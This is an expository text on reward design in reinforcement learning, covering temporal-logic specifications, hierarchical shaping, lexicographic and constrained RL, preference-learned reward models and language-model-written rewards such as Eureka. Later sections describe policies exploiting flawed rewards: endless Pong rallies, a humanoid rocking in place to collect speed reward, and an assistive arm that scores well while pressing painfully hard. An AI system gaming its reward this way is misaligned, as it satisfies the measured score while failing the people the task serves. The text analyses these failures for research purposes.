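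Kwon and colleagues tested the method on three small worlds and on Half-Cheetah, where the robot had to reach five locations in turn. The method generally learned faster than reward machines with potential-based shaping, and its advantage was largest when part of the task was impossible. One exception was an office grid with unreliable movement, where the robot seems to have gone to the nearest coffee even though this made the rest of its route longer. The designer still chooses how often to update the reward and by how much. In tests of these settings on impossible tasks, the increases ranged from 2,000 to 10,000.

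### Refining a formula automatically

A formula can be correct but too vague to learn from. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) describe a robot that must pass through a middle region to reach a goal. Part of that region is a trap with no exit, but the formula permits the robot to enter it, and a robot that does can never reach the goal.

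Their program, AutoSpec, looks for the stage at which the policy fails and tries four repairs in turn:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that successful trajectories reached, and mark places where the robot failed as unsafe.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along the successful trajectories.
3. Restrict the starting region to places from which the robot has succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region that the formula already mentions.

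Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. In their test with a trap, the first repair raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. On randomly generated maps with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60% and increased training time from 240 to 390 seconds. Success rates multiply across stages, so a policy that completes each of four stages 90% of the time completes all four in only 66% of its attempts.

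AutoSpec needs some successful trajectories. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with a learning algorithm that spread its exploration over all stages, several stages had no successes and AutoSpec could not repair anything. The proof also takes the original formula as given. If a designer forgot to forbid collisions, every refined version may permit them too.

### Checking a formula before training

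The main practical benefit of a formula is that a designer can test it on a single trajectory, without training a policy. For example, checking "always within 1 cm from step 20 onwards" distinguishes an arm that stopped on the target from one that stopped 5 cm short, which Reacher's return alone cannot do. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm produced the movement, and a colleague who has never seen the code can judge whether 1 cm and step 20 are reasonable choices.

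Such checks are worth doing because published formulas can contain mistakes. In the toaster task, the robot must avoid both the table and the toaster, so the robustness value should use the smaller of the two margins. The formula Li and colleagues published uses the larger, which would register a violation only if the gripper were inside both at once. The trained robot avoided the toaster, so their software presumably generated the correct formula.

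The Boolean monitor for LunarLander contains the clause "always outside the view", with a weight of −20, but the designers probably meant to penalise leaving the view. Under Adalat and Belardinelli's rules, a clause of this form is a safety requirement. The craft starts high enough to count as outside the view, so it breaks the requirement as soon as it descends into view. Taken literally, the monitor then gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode, even if the craft lands perfectly. Testing the formula on one recorded landing and one crash would have revealed the error.

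## Hierarchical potential-based shaping: ranking safety, goal and comfort

In a temporal-logic formula that joins its conditions with AND, every condition counts equally. A lander that tilts too far during descent fails the formula, and so does one that crashes, although few designers would consider those failures equally bad. *HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) proposes hierarchical potential-based reward shaping, in which the designer sorts the conditions into safety, target and comfort classes, and the order of the classes replaces hand-chosen weights.

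### Four keywords and three classes

Each requirement is an inequality f(s) ≥ 0 about the current state, with one of four keywords in front.

| Keyword | Class | Met if the inequality holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ensure | Safety | at every step | The car doesn't touch the wall |
| achieve | Target | at least once | The car completes a lap |
| conquer | Target | from some step until the end | The lander stays on the pad |
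| encourage | Comfort | as often as possible (it can't fail) | The car steers gently |

A task has exactly one target and any number of other requirements. An episode ends when the agent violates a safety requirement, reaches the goal, or runs out of time.

### The potential

In every state, each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. Safety scores are all or nothing. Target and comfort requirements score 1 if the inequality holds and otherwise 1 − f/l, where l is the most negative value f can take. With one requirement of each class, scored S, T and C, the potential is

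Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·C

Every further comfort requirement adds another S·T·C term with its own C. The reward for a step is

r = R + Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

where R is 1 if the target inequality holds in the new state and 0 otherwise.

In the driving task, T is the fraction of the lap completed. *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2021) sets the limit for comfortable steering at 0.1, on a scale where full lock is 1. The worst value of f is then 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and steering at 0.55 scores 1 − 0.45/0.9 = 0.5.

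| Situation | S | T | C | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of a lap, gentle steering | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Quarter of a lap, steering at 0.55 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 80% of a lap, gentle steering | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 80% of a lap, steering at 0.55 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% of a lap, touching the wall | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

The same harsh steering lowers the potential by 0.125 early in the lap and by 0.4 near the end, because comfort is weighted by the car's progress. This is odd for this task, since passengers presumably care as much about comfort in the first corner as in the last.

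Safety comes strictly first in this potential, because any safe state scores at least 1 and an unsafe one scores 0. The target does not strictly outrank comfort. The full driving task has five comfort requirements, so a car that meets all of them halfway round scores 1 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 4, while one that meets none of them at the finish scores 2.

### What the theorem guarantees

Because Ψ depends only on the state, the policy-invariance theorem applies. Berducci and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under R alone.

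But R contains only the target. Safety affects R because a violation ends the episode and prevents further reward, and comfort doesn't affect it. Suppose one car finishes 90% of its laps and crashes in the rest, while another finishes 89% and runs out of time in the others. The first car scores higher under R, despite its crashes.

The proof also assumes no discounting, but all the experiments used γ = 0.99. As in LunarLander, 1% of the potential therefore remains as a running reward at each step, and the last potential stays in the return unless the code sets it to zero.

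These departures may help because they reward comfort directly. If the guarantee held exactly, comfort could affect only how quickly the agent learns and which of several equally good policies it ends up with.

### Eight tasks and a common score

Berducci and colleagues tested HPRS on eight simulated tasks: a cart-pole and a lunar lander, each with an added obstacle; a two-legged walker on flat and on rough ground; two driving tasks; a four-legged "ant"; and a humanoid. They compared it with each task's hand-written reward, two rewards based on temporal logic, and two weighted sums of the same requirements. One sum weighted the requirements equally, and the other used weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort.

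Every policy also got a separate score that no learner trained on:

F = safety + ½ · target + ¼ · comfort

Safety and target are each 1 or 0 for the whole episode, and comfort is the average share of steps on which the comfort requirements hold. An unsafe episode scores at most 0.75, a safe one at least 1, and a safe one that meets the target at least 1.5. F is itself a weighted sum, but it ranks episodes correctly because its two larger terms are binary.

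Averaging F over episodes doesn't preserve this order. Without the comfort term, a policy that is always safe but never finishes averages 1, while one that crashes in 30% of episodes and finishes the rest averages 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. Success rates are therefore easier to interpret. The table gives them as the percentage of episodes that were safe and met the target, over 50 test episodes for each trained policy.

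| Task | Hand-written | Equal weights | Decreasing weights | Robustness value | HPRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 78 | 90 | 78 | 0 | 87 |
| Lunar lander | 72 | 91 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Walker, flat | 99 | 40 | 43 | 45 | 96 |
| Walker, rough | 29 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 85 |
| Driving alone | 74 | 69 | 75 | 32 | 73 |
| Following a car | 97 | 73 | 81 | 12 | 99 |
| Ant | 96 | 73 | 7 | 0 | 90 |
| Humanoid | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |

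HPRS was the only reward that did reasonably well on every task. Its clearest win was with the walker on rough ground. It only tied with the weighted sums on the lander.

Berducci and colleagues write that HPRS came within 5% of the best reward in every task, but by this measure it trailed the hand-written reward by 6 points on the ant and 25 on the humanoid. The hand-written rewards were at a disadvantage because their designers hadn't written them for these exact requirements. But the learning algorithm's settings for the cart-pole, lander, walker and driving tasks came from tuning on the original rewards.

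The reward based on robustness values often produced policies that were safe but failed at the task. Landers trained with it avoided safety violations in 92% of episodes and never met the target.

### A test on small racing cars

Berducci and colleagues also ran the trained driving policies on real one-tenth-scale cars. Each car sensed its surroundings with a laser scanner and set its speed and steering angle ten times a second. One completed a lap of a narrow 21-metre track, and another followed a leading car at a comfortable distance.

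This shows that policies trained with HPRS can work outside the simulator, but the paper reports no success rate for the real cars and no comparison with cars trained on another reward. The abstract credits the hierarchical design with a transfer "without any domain adaptation", but training randomly varied the simulated motors, steering and sensor noise, a standard way to prepare a policy for real hardware.

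### Strict ranking

HPRS still adds its terms into one number. A strict, or *lexicographic*, ranking works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train policies this way by predicting the return for each objective separately. In each state, their value-based algorithm keeps the actions whose predicted safety return is within a small tolerance τ of the best, then chooses among those by the next objective.

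Without a tolerance, the first objective determines almost every choice, because exact ties are rare. Here are four made-up ways to drive, each with the penalty weights C that would select it under the reward "progress − C × crash risk".

| Policy | Crash risk per trip | Progress | Weights that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | Above 60,000 |
| Drive slowly | 0.01% | 6 | 10,000 to 60,000 |
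| Drive normally | 0.05% | 10 | 103 to 10,000 |
| Drive fast | 2% | 12 | Below 103 |

Under a strict ranking with safety first, the car stays parked even if driving slowly would earn a million points of progress, because no amount of progress makes up for a one in 10,000 risk. Most car owners don't rank safety this way, since they accept some risk in order to travel.

A large enough penalty has the same effect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues that sets the reward for unsafe endings low enough that the best policy should minimise the chance of reaching them.

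Something similar may have happened in an experiment by Skalse and colleagues. In a grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, a random push moved the learner 10% of the time, so any route near an unsafe square carried some risk. The value-based ranked learner was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. Two other ranked learners earned the most, so the ranking alone doesn't explain the failure. Tercan and Prabhu also note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that earlier ranked methods could fail to reach the goal.

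A tolerance of 0.05 percentage points would let normal driving tie with staying parked, and normal driving would then win on progress. But the algorithm applies the tolerance τ at every decision, so the losses can add up to τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100τ, or 5 percentage points, which would be enough to allow fast driving.

Another option is to move the goal up the ranking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) ranks reaching the goal above some of its rules of conduct, so the agent looks for the most compliant path to the goal. Avoiding outright violations still ranks above the goal, so the parked car would stay parked if crash risk counted as a violation.

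### A cap instead of a price

*Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises the return while keeping the expected total cost below a cap. With a cap of 0.1% on crash risk, the best policy in the table is normal driving. Any weight between 103 and 10,000 would give the same answer, but the designer only needs to state an acceptable risk, not find that range.

A common method still uses a penalty weight λ, but adjusts it during training:

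λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − cap))

If the cap is 40, the measured cost is 60 and the step size η is 0.01, λ rises by 0.2. λ falls when the cost is below the cap. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, propose constraints as a general way to specify behaviour, beyond their usual role in safety. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) applied constraints to several legged robots, in simulation and on real hardware, leaving only one reward coefficient to tune.

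The case against fixed weights is strongest when a requirement is non-negotiable. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe a neural network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a penalty weight that met this requirement took seven training runs, while a constrained method can meet it in one.

Sometimes no fixed weight works. In another example from Ramirez and colleagues, the task is to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, for x between 0 and 90 degrees. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees, but minimising cos x + c · sin x gives either 0 or 90 degrees whatever c is. The same problem arose with the bounding hopper, which no weights could select. An adjustable weight found the answer only with a damped version of the update. Ramirez and colleagues still consider penalties appropriate for soft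 preferences.

A cap also has a drawback, because it gives no credit for extra safety below the limit. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results on a simulated driving task with a cost cap of 40. One method had a cost of 0 and a reward of 6.6, while the paper's own method stayed under the cap with a reward of 18.3. The cap favours the paper's method, although a strict ranking with safety first would favour the one with zero cost.

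The cap also has to be achievable. *LPPG-RL* (2025) points out that a set of unranked constraints has no solution if the constraints conflict. On an icy road where even the most careful driving carries a 1% crash risk, a cap of 0.1% rules out every way of making the trip. A ranking would still pick the safest one, which is useful if the designer doesn't know how much safety is possible.

Some methods combine the two. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns from recorded data, first minimising a safety cost and then maximising reward while keeping that cost under a limit. The second phase can lose some of the safety gained in the first, as long as the cost stays within the limit. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by two of the researchers behind HPRS, turns the safety requirements into constraints and leaves only target and comfort in the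 potential.

### Choices left to the designer

HPRS needs no weights between classes, but someone has to assign each requirement to a class. In the driving task, keeping above a minimum speed is a comfort requirement, but on a motorway it might be a safety requirement.

The thresholds matter just as much. Berducci and colleagues set the lander's comfort limit at 60 degrees of tilt, and it stayed within that limit 99% of the time whether or not training included the comfort requirements. The walker's limit was 5 degrees, and on flat ground, adding the comfort requirements raised the time it spent within that limit from 33% to 80%.

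The normalising ranges act as hidden weights. Suppose a lander is 5 units short of its target area. Its target score is 0.5 if the range is 10 units, the worst possible shortfall, and 0.75 if the designer sets the range to 20. The wider range halves the reward for each unit of progress and makes comfort count for more while the lander is far away.

Every requirement in a class has a weight of 1, so splitting one into two doubles its influence. Requirements in the same class can also conflict. When Berducci and colleagues added the comfort requirements to the driving task, the car stayed below the maximum speed 99% of the time, up from 36%, but above the minimum only 48% of the time, down from 89%. A designer who objects to the slower driving would have to change a threshold, move the minimum speed to another class, or go back to choosing weights.

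## Rewards learned from human comparisons or written by language models

HPRS replaces most weights with a ranking, but a designer still has to write an inequality for every requirement. Two other approaches don't need the designer to write the reward. In one, people compare examples of behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward from their choices. In the other, a language model writes the reward as a program and revises it after a policy has trained on it.

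### Fitting a reward to choices between clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games on human choices between short video clips. Three processes run side by side:

1. A neural network, the *reward model*, predicts a reward for each step, and a standard algorithm trains the policy to maximise it.
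2. The program selects pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or skips the pair.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards added up over each clip. The model's probability that the person prefers the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training minimises the *loss*, which is −ln of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

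| R₁ − R₂ | Probability of choosing clip 1 | Loss if the person chooses clip 1 | Loss if the person chooses clip 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When a person's choice contradicts a confident prediction, the loss is large and the model changes a lot, even if the person chose by mistake. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss at −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. Without this assumption, one wrong answer on a pair whose reward sums differ by 10 would have a loss of about 10.

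Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any of these predictions, because both clips are equally long. The choices therefore can't determine a survival bonus, which matters in Hopper when a fall ends the episode. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by making all episodes equally long and replacing the ending rule with a penalty that the reward model had to learn. They explained that ending an episode early gives the learner information about the task that should come only from people.

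### What the raters judged

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons per task to train agents on eight simulated robot tasks, including Hopper and Reacher. These agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. Human comparisons were 50% to 100% as efficient as comparisons computed from the true reward, though each human result comes from a single training run.

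In the best-known result, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 choices that the researchers made in under an hour. Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 choices. Both behaviours are easy to recognise, but Christiano and colleagues thought it was unclear how to write a reward for them.

For the standard tasks, most raters were contractors who worked from short written instructions. In Hopper, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move to the right, and raters compared its height only if the two clips were roughly tied. This ranks the two criteria strictly, with a tolerance of whatever difference a rater fails to notice.

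The instructions for Reacher state that being near the target for a while and far from it for a while is worse than staying at an intermediate distance. Gymnasium's Reacher reward doesn't favor the intermediate distance, because a fingertip that spends half the clip on the target and half 20 cm away has the same average distance as one that stays 10 cm away. But the average squared distance is 200 cm² for the first and 100 cm² for the second, so a rater who follows the instructions teaches something closer to a squared penalty. Reacher's feedback came from one of the researchers, but the example shows that one sentence of instructions to raters can change a task as much as a change in the formula.

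Christiano and colleagues also removed the torque penalties from the tasks, because raters can't judge torque from a clip.

Much of the later work tries to get more information from each minute of a rater's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges all the clips in a tree, with similar behaviour on neighbouring branches. The user picks two groups and marks one as better, which yields many pairwise preferences at once. In a test with experts, this produced 86.7% more preferences than comparing pairs one at a time. Preferences from the same group judgement aren't independent, so the gain in information is probably smaller. In simulated tests on six robot tasks, the final policies' returns were 69% higher.

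### Training a new policy on a learned reward

The reward model is most reliable for behaviour that people have compared, and training moves the policy away from that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training corrects such errors as they appear.

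Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that errors in the learned reward get worse when irrelevant features correlate with good behaviour, when the preference comparisons contain mistakes, and when information about the state is missing. Policies then reached unfamiliar states where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low.

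A good final policy doesn't prove that the learned reward is good, because the policy and the reward model developed together. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) therefore tests the finished reward model by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. This test is especially relevant to benchmarks, where every new algorithm trains from scratch on the same reward.

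In Half-Cheetah, McKinney and colleagues collected 2,000 computer-generated choices over 50 rounds and varied how long the original policy trained between rounds. Longer training, up to 8 million steps in total, produced better original policies but worse new ones. With 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed a robot that already ran well, while with 1 million they ranged from poor to good running. The authors suggest that with 8 million steps the reward model learned to tell good running from very good running, but not how to guide an untrained policy.

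A second experiment used a grid with an inner and an outer room, where the learner should stay in the inner one. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, so the choices hardly constrained the rewards there, and some reward models gave a few of its cells very high values. New policies trained on a single reward model sometimes did much better than the originals, but almost as often did much worse, with a true return near zero. Averaging five reward models removed these failures. If one model wrongly gives a cell 10 points and the other four give it nothing, the average is 2, which may be too little to attract the policy.

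The two experiments don't establish a general remedy. McKinney and colleagues tested the average of several models only in the grid world, and in another grid world, training the original policy for longer did no noticeable harm. The true rewards were also simple, so failing to recover them is a bad sign for harder tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the retraining test on rewards they had repaired with comparisons. New policies came close to the best achievable performance in the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks. Because performance in the glucose task declined with longer training, they advise training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. This advice is hard to follow in a benchmark, since different algorithms need different numbers of steps.

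Reward repair depends partly on the written formula it starts from. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random neural network instead of a faulty but informative formula, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance in their grid world. The method also depends on the quality of people's choices. Performance held up when the choices were slightly noisier but dropped when the noise doubled. With doubled noise, people judge a pair correctly 75% of the time if they would otherwise have judged it correctly 90% of the time.

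Another way to keep existing knowledge is to train a reward model on demonstrations first and then adjust it with comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can stall. When training switched from demonstrations to comparisons after 400,000 steps, the gradient that updates the model fell almost to zero, so the model stopped changing. The paper's manipulation method, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used as a baseline, avoids this by leaving the old reward unchanged and learning a separate correction. However, some tasks used 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, and 10,000 would take a person about 11 hours at four seconds each.

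A reward model that works for many tasks would spread this effort across them. *Robometer* (2026) trains such a model for robots to predict progress on a task and to compare trajectories. The model ranked policies more accurately when trained on both objectives than when trained only to predict progress. On two tasks, policies learned faster with a version also trained on failed attempts than with versions trained only on successes. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, because a model trained only on good behaviour has little basis for scoring bad behaviour.

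### Eureka's loop

A learned reward model is a neural network, so a designer can't read its weights as exchange rates. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had the language model GPT-4 write rewards as ordinary program code instead. The method automates manual trial and error:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the code that defines the robot's measurements, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward programs.
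2. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each program that runs.
3. A separate score, such as forward speed or success rate, picks the best policy and the reward that produced it.
4. GPT-4 receives the winning program and a log of how the score and each reward term changed during training. It then writes 16 revised programs.
5. After five rounds, the program returns the reward with the best score so far.

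Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each training up to 80 policies. They then trained five new policies on each final reward, which reduces the advantage of picking a lucky run.

The Eureka paper reports that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% apparently includes ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one suite and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29. However, the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage.

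In one experiment, Eureka started from an expert's reward. Two robot hands had to lift a kettle and a bucket and bring the spout to the bucket. Let R be the total distance from the right hand's five fingers to the kettle's handle, L the same for the left hand and the bucket, and D the distance from spout to bucket. The expert's reward was

1 + (0.5 − 2D) − R − L

and the revised one was

5 · (1 − 2D) − 3 · (1 − e^(−0.1R)) − 2 · (1 − e^(−0.1L))

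In both versions, the D term counts only when both hands are close to their handles. This term stayed near zero in the first training run, so GPT-4 increased it. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%.

The revised reward keeps the same three terms but trades them off very differently. Under the expert's formula, bringing the spout 1 cm closer raised the reward as much as reducing R by 2 cm. Under the new formula, at the typical value of R in the log, it raises the reward as much as reducing R by about 35 cm. The new weights of 5, 3 and 2 make the change look smaller because they don't include the factor of 0.1 in the exponents.

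### Comparing the successors

Many researchers have since proposed changes to this loop, usually testing them on different tasks with different language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, rebuilt 14 methods in a common framework called BIRD and compared six of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran for five rounds of eight candidates and trained 40 policies, except for one method that trains only one policy per round.

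The comparison covers 21 tasks: ten robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, five MuJoCo tasks including Hopper and Reacher, four Assistax tasks in which a robot arm assists a person, and two HumanoidBench tasks, walking and crawling.

Five of the six methods are *supervised*, meaning they receive a trusted score during the search. The sixth, RDA, is *unsupervised*. It instead uses a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, to rate how well each policy completed the task, based on frames of the policy's behaviour.

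REvolve did best overall. It keeps several groups of rewards and combines them, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward. RDA did better on HumanoidBench, but the other differences between methods were mostly within the margin of error.

BIRD's researchers then switched 30 design choices on or off in three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training, instead of the last version
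- giving the language model a summary of the results
- choosing rewards by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the conversation

If none of the 30 choices had an effect, nearly one on average would still look helpful by chance at the 95% level, so one of the four may be a fluke. The environment's source code, feedback on individual reward terms and advice on reward design showed no clear benefit. The result for feedback is surprising, since Eureka's scores had dropped by 29% on one suite without it. Newer language models may need this feedback less, or it may help mainly on the tasks Ma and colleagues used.

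### Two simple recipes

The researchers also built two new methods, ERA-U and ERA-S. They started from RDA, tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks and stopped when one beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. The result, ERA-U, adds five features to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The program tests each policy's best version, as judged by its own reward.
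- The judge gives a continuous score.
- The judge sees data on the simulation's state as well as images.
- The previous winner stays unless a new reward beats it.

ERA-S is identical, except that it ranks rewards by a trusted score instead of the judge's rating.

The paper ranks all eight methods with a Bradley–Terry rating, fitted to the wins from comparing every run of one method with every run of another on the same task. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second. They kept those places when all seven tasks used during development were removed, so it is unlikely that the recipes merely fit those tasks. ERA-U's lead over REvolve may be within the margin of error, because the paper elsewhere lists REvolve as the one supervised method that ERA-U doesn't beat. Older methods had the best average on seven of the 20 tasks that separated the methods.

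ERA-U's result is notable because the method never uses the trusted score. ERA-S does, and on MuJoCo, Assistax and HumanoidBench the trusted score is the reference reward. For Hopper, the language model therefore doesn't see Gymnasium's hand-written weighted sum, but ERA-S still uses that sum to decide which of the model's rewards to keep.

### Mostly weighted sums again

Later rounds of the search brought smaller and smaller improvements. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers a likely explanation: most of the generated programs are themselves weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, making large structural changes less often. The kettle reward is an earlier example of adjusting coefficients, although its revision also changed the shape of two terms.

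The language model therefore writes the reward instead of the designer, but still in the usual form. A designer can check its programs with the same arithmetic used for the Hopper and LunarLander rewards, for example by calculating whether a crash scores higher than standing still.

To see where the search was heading, the researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward. Their measure, the *EPIC distance*, ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. It is 0 for rewards that favour the same policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. In terms of the correlation ρ between the two rewards after these adjustments, it is

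√((1 − ρ) / 2)

On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested had a distance of about 0.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. On the MuJoCo tasks, distances ranged from 0.3 to 0.45, which corresponds to correlations from 0.82 to about 0.6.

More rounds of search didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference. Of 40 combinations of method and Meta-World task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. Rewards closer to the reference didn't produce better policies either, with correlations of −0.08 and 0.08. The search evidently found rewards that trained policies well without recovering the original formula.

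These measurements fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a reward can change a lot while staying equally far from the reference. Counting the revisions that changed only coefficients would test the claim directly.

Revision still helps on difficult tasks. With the total fixed at 16 rewards, writing them all at once or over several rounds made little difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three harder tasks, having the language model write them all at once did worst. The quality of first attempts can also vary widely. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

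### High scores for strange behaviour

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
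| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

In HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some thrashed about when they were supposed to walk or crawl.

The researchers also wrote two policies by hand to check whether poor training was to blame. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The reward therefore permits these behaviours regardless of the training algorithm.

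HumanoidBench multiplies scores for posture, speed and low effort, in the style of the DeepMind Control Suite and its tolerance functions. A product can't penalise something that none of its factors measures, such as which way the robot faces. A robot can also exploit the reward by rocking back and forth, because the reward depends on speed at each step. Suppose it sways forward at the target speed of 1 metre per second for three quarters of the time and jerks back at 3 metres per second for the rest. It ends up where it started, but gets the full score for speed on 75% of its steps. A reward for net distance over the whole episode would be zero.

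In Assistax, the raters were too generous because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the person. A simulated arm whose task was to scratch an itch scored well on the reference reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but in a sum over 1,000 steps, many good steps can outweigh a brief spike. If the force were instead required to stay below a limit at all times, a single step above the limit would violate the requirement. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences.

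The study is too small to show how common such behaviour is, and it included only two tasks from HumanoidBench. The raters chose clips to cover a range of scores, so nine in 67 isn't an estimate of how often training goes wrong. Both raters helped write the paper and knew its purpose, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). The correlation for Assistax is also very uncertain (95% interval 0 to 0.76).

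The scripted policies are stronger evidence, because one example proves that a reward can be exploited. Whether unnatural movement is a fault depends on the designer's goal. Half-Cheetah's cartwheels may be acceptable if the designer wants only speed, but a robot that rocks in place when asked to walk or crawl has failed under any reasonable reading of the task.

### What each approach asks of people

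| Approach | What people provide | Where errors can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model from comparisons | Instructions for raters and hundreds or thousands of choices | Qualities the clips don't show, and states nobody has compared |
| Repair of a written reward | A rough formula, a reference policy and comparisons | Longer training than the repair covered |
| Eureka and other supervised methods | A task description, a simulator and a trusted score | Anything the score leaves out |
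| RDA, ERA-U | A task description and a simulator | A judge that can't see or recognise success |

A trusted score is easier to write than a training reward because it doesn't have to guide an untrained policy. For many robot-arm tasks, it can just record whether the object reached its target position. Writing one is difficult when how the robot moves matters as much as the outcome. Ma and colleagues give the example of running with a stable gait, which is hard to define mathematically.

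Replacing the score with a judge saves this work but introduces a different weakness. For poor policies in BIRD's study, the vision-language model matched the benchmark scores about as closely as the human raters did. For good policies, its average error rose to about 0.42, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23. An unsupervised method that relies on such a judge may get a less useful signal as its policies start to succeed. Showing the judge measurements such as speed or contact force should help, but someone has to know which measurements matter.

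Using language models also shifts work from people to computers. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human choices for an Atari game would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. BIRD's main experiments needed almost no human judgement during the search, but each search used an average of about 1.5 million tokens of language-model text, in addition to the 40 training runs.

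People can also give feedback in words. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run by having GPT-4 write one reward at a time while a person described the result. The first reward produced forward squat jumps, the second a duck walk with a low torso, and the third hopping on one foot. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the final runner to the one from Eureka's automatic search, although the final runner was slightly slower. The person needed only a sentence or two per round, but also had to check the code. While correcting the hopping, GPT-4 deleted the penalty for a low torso that it had added one round earlier, and the person had to ask GPT-4 to restore it.
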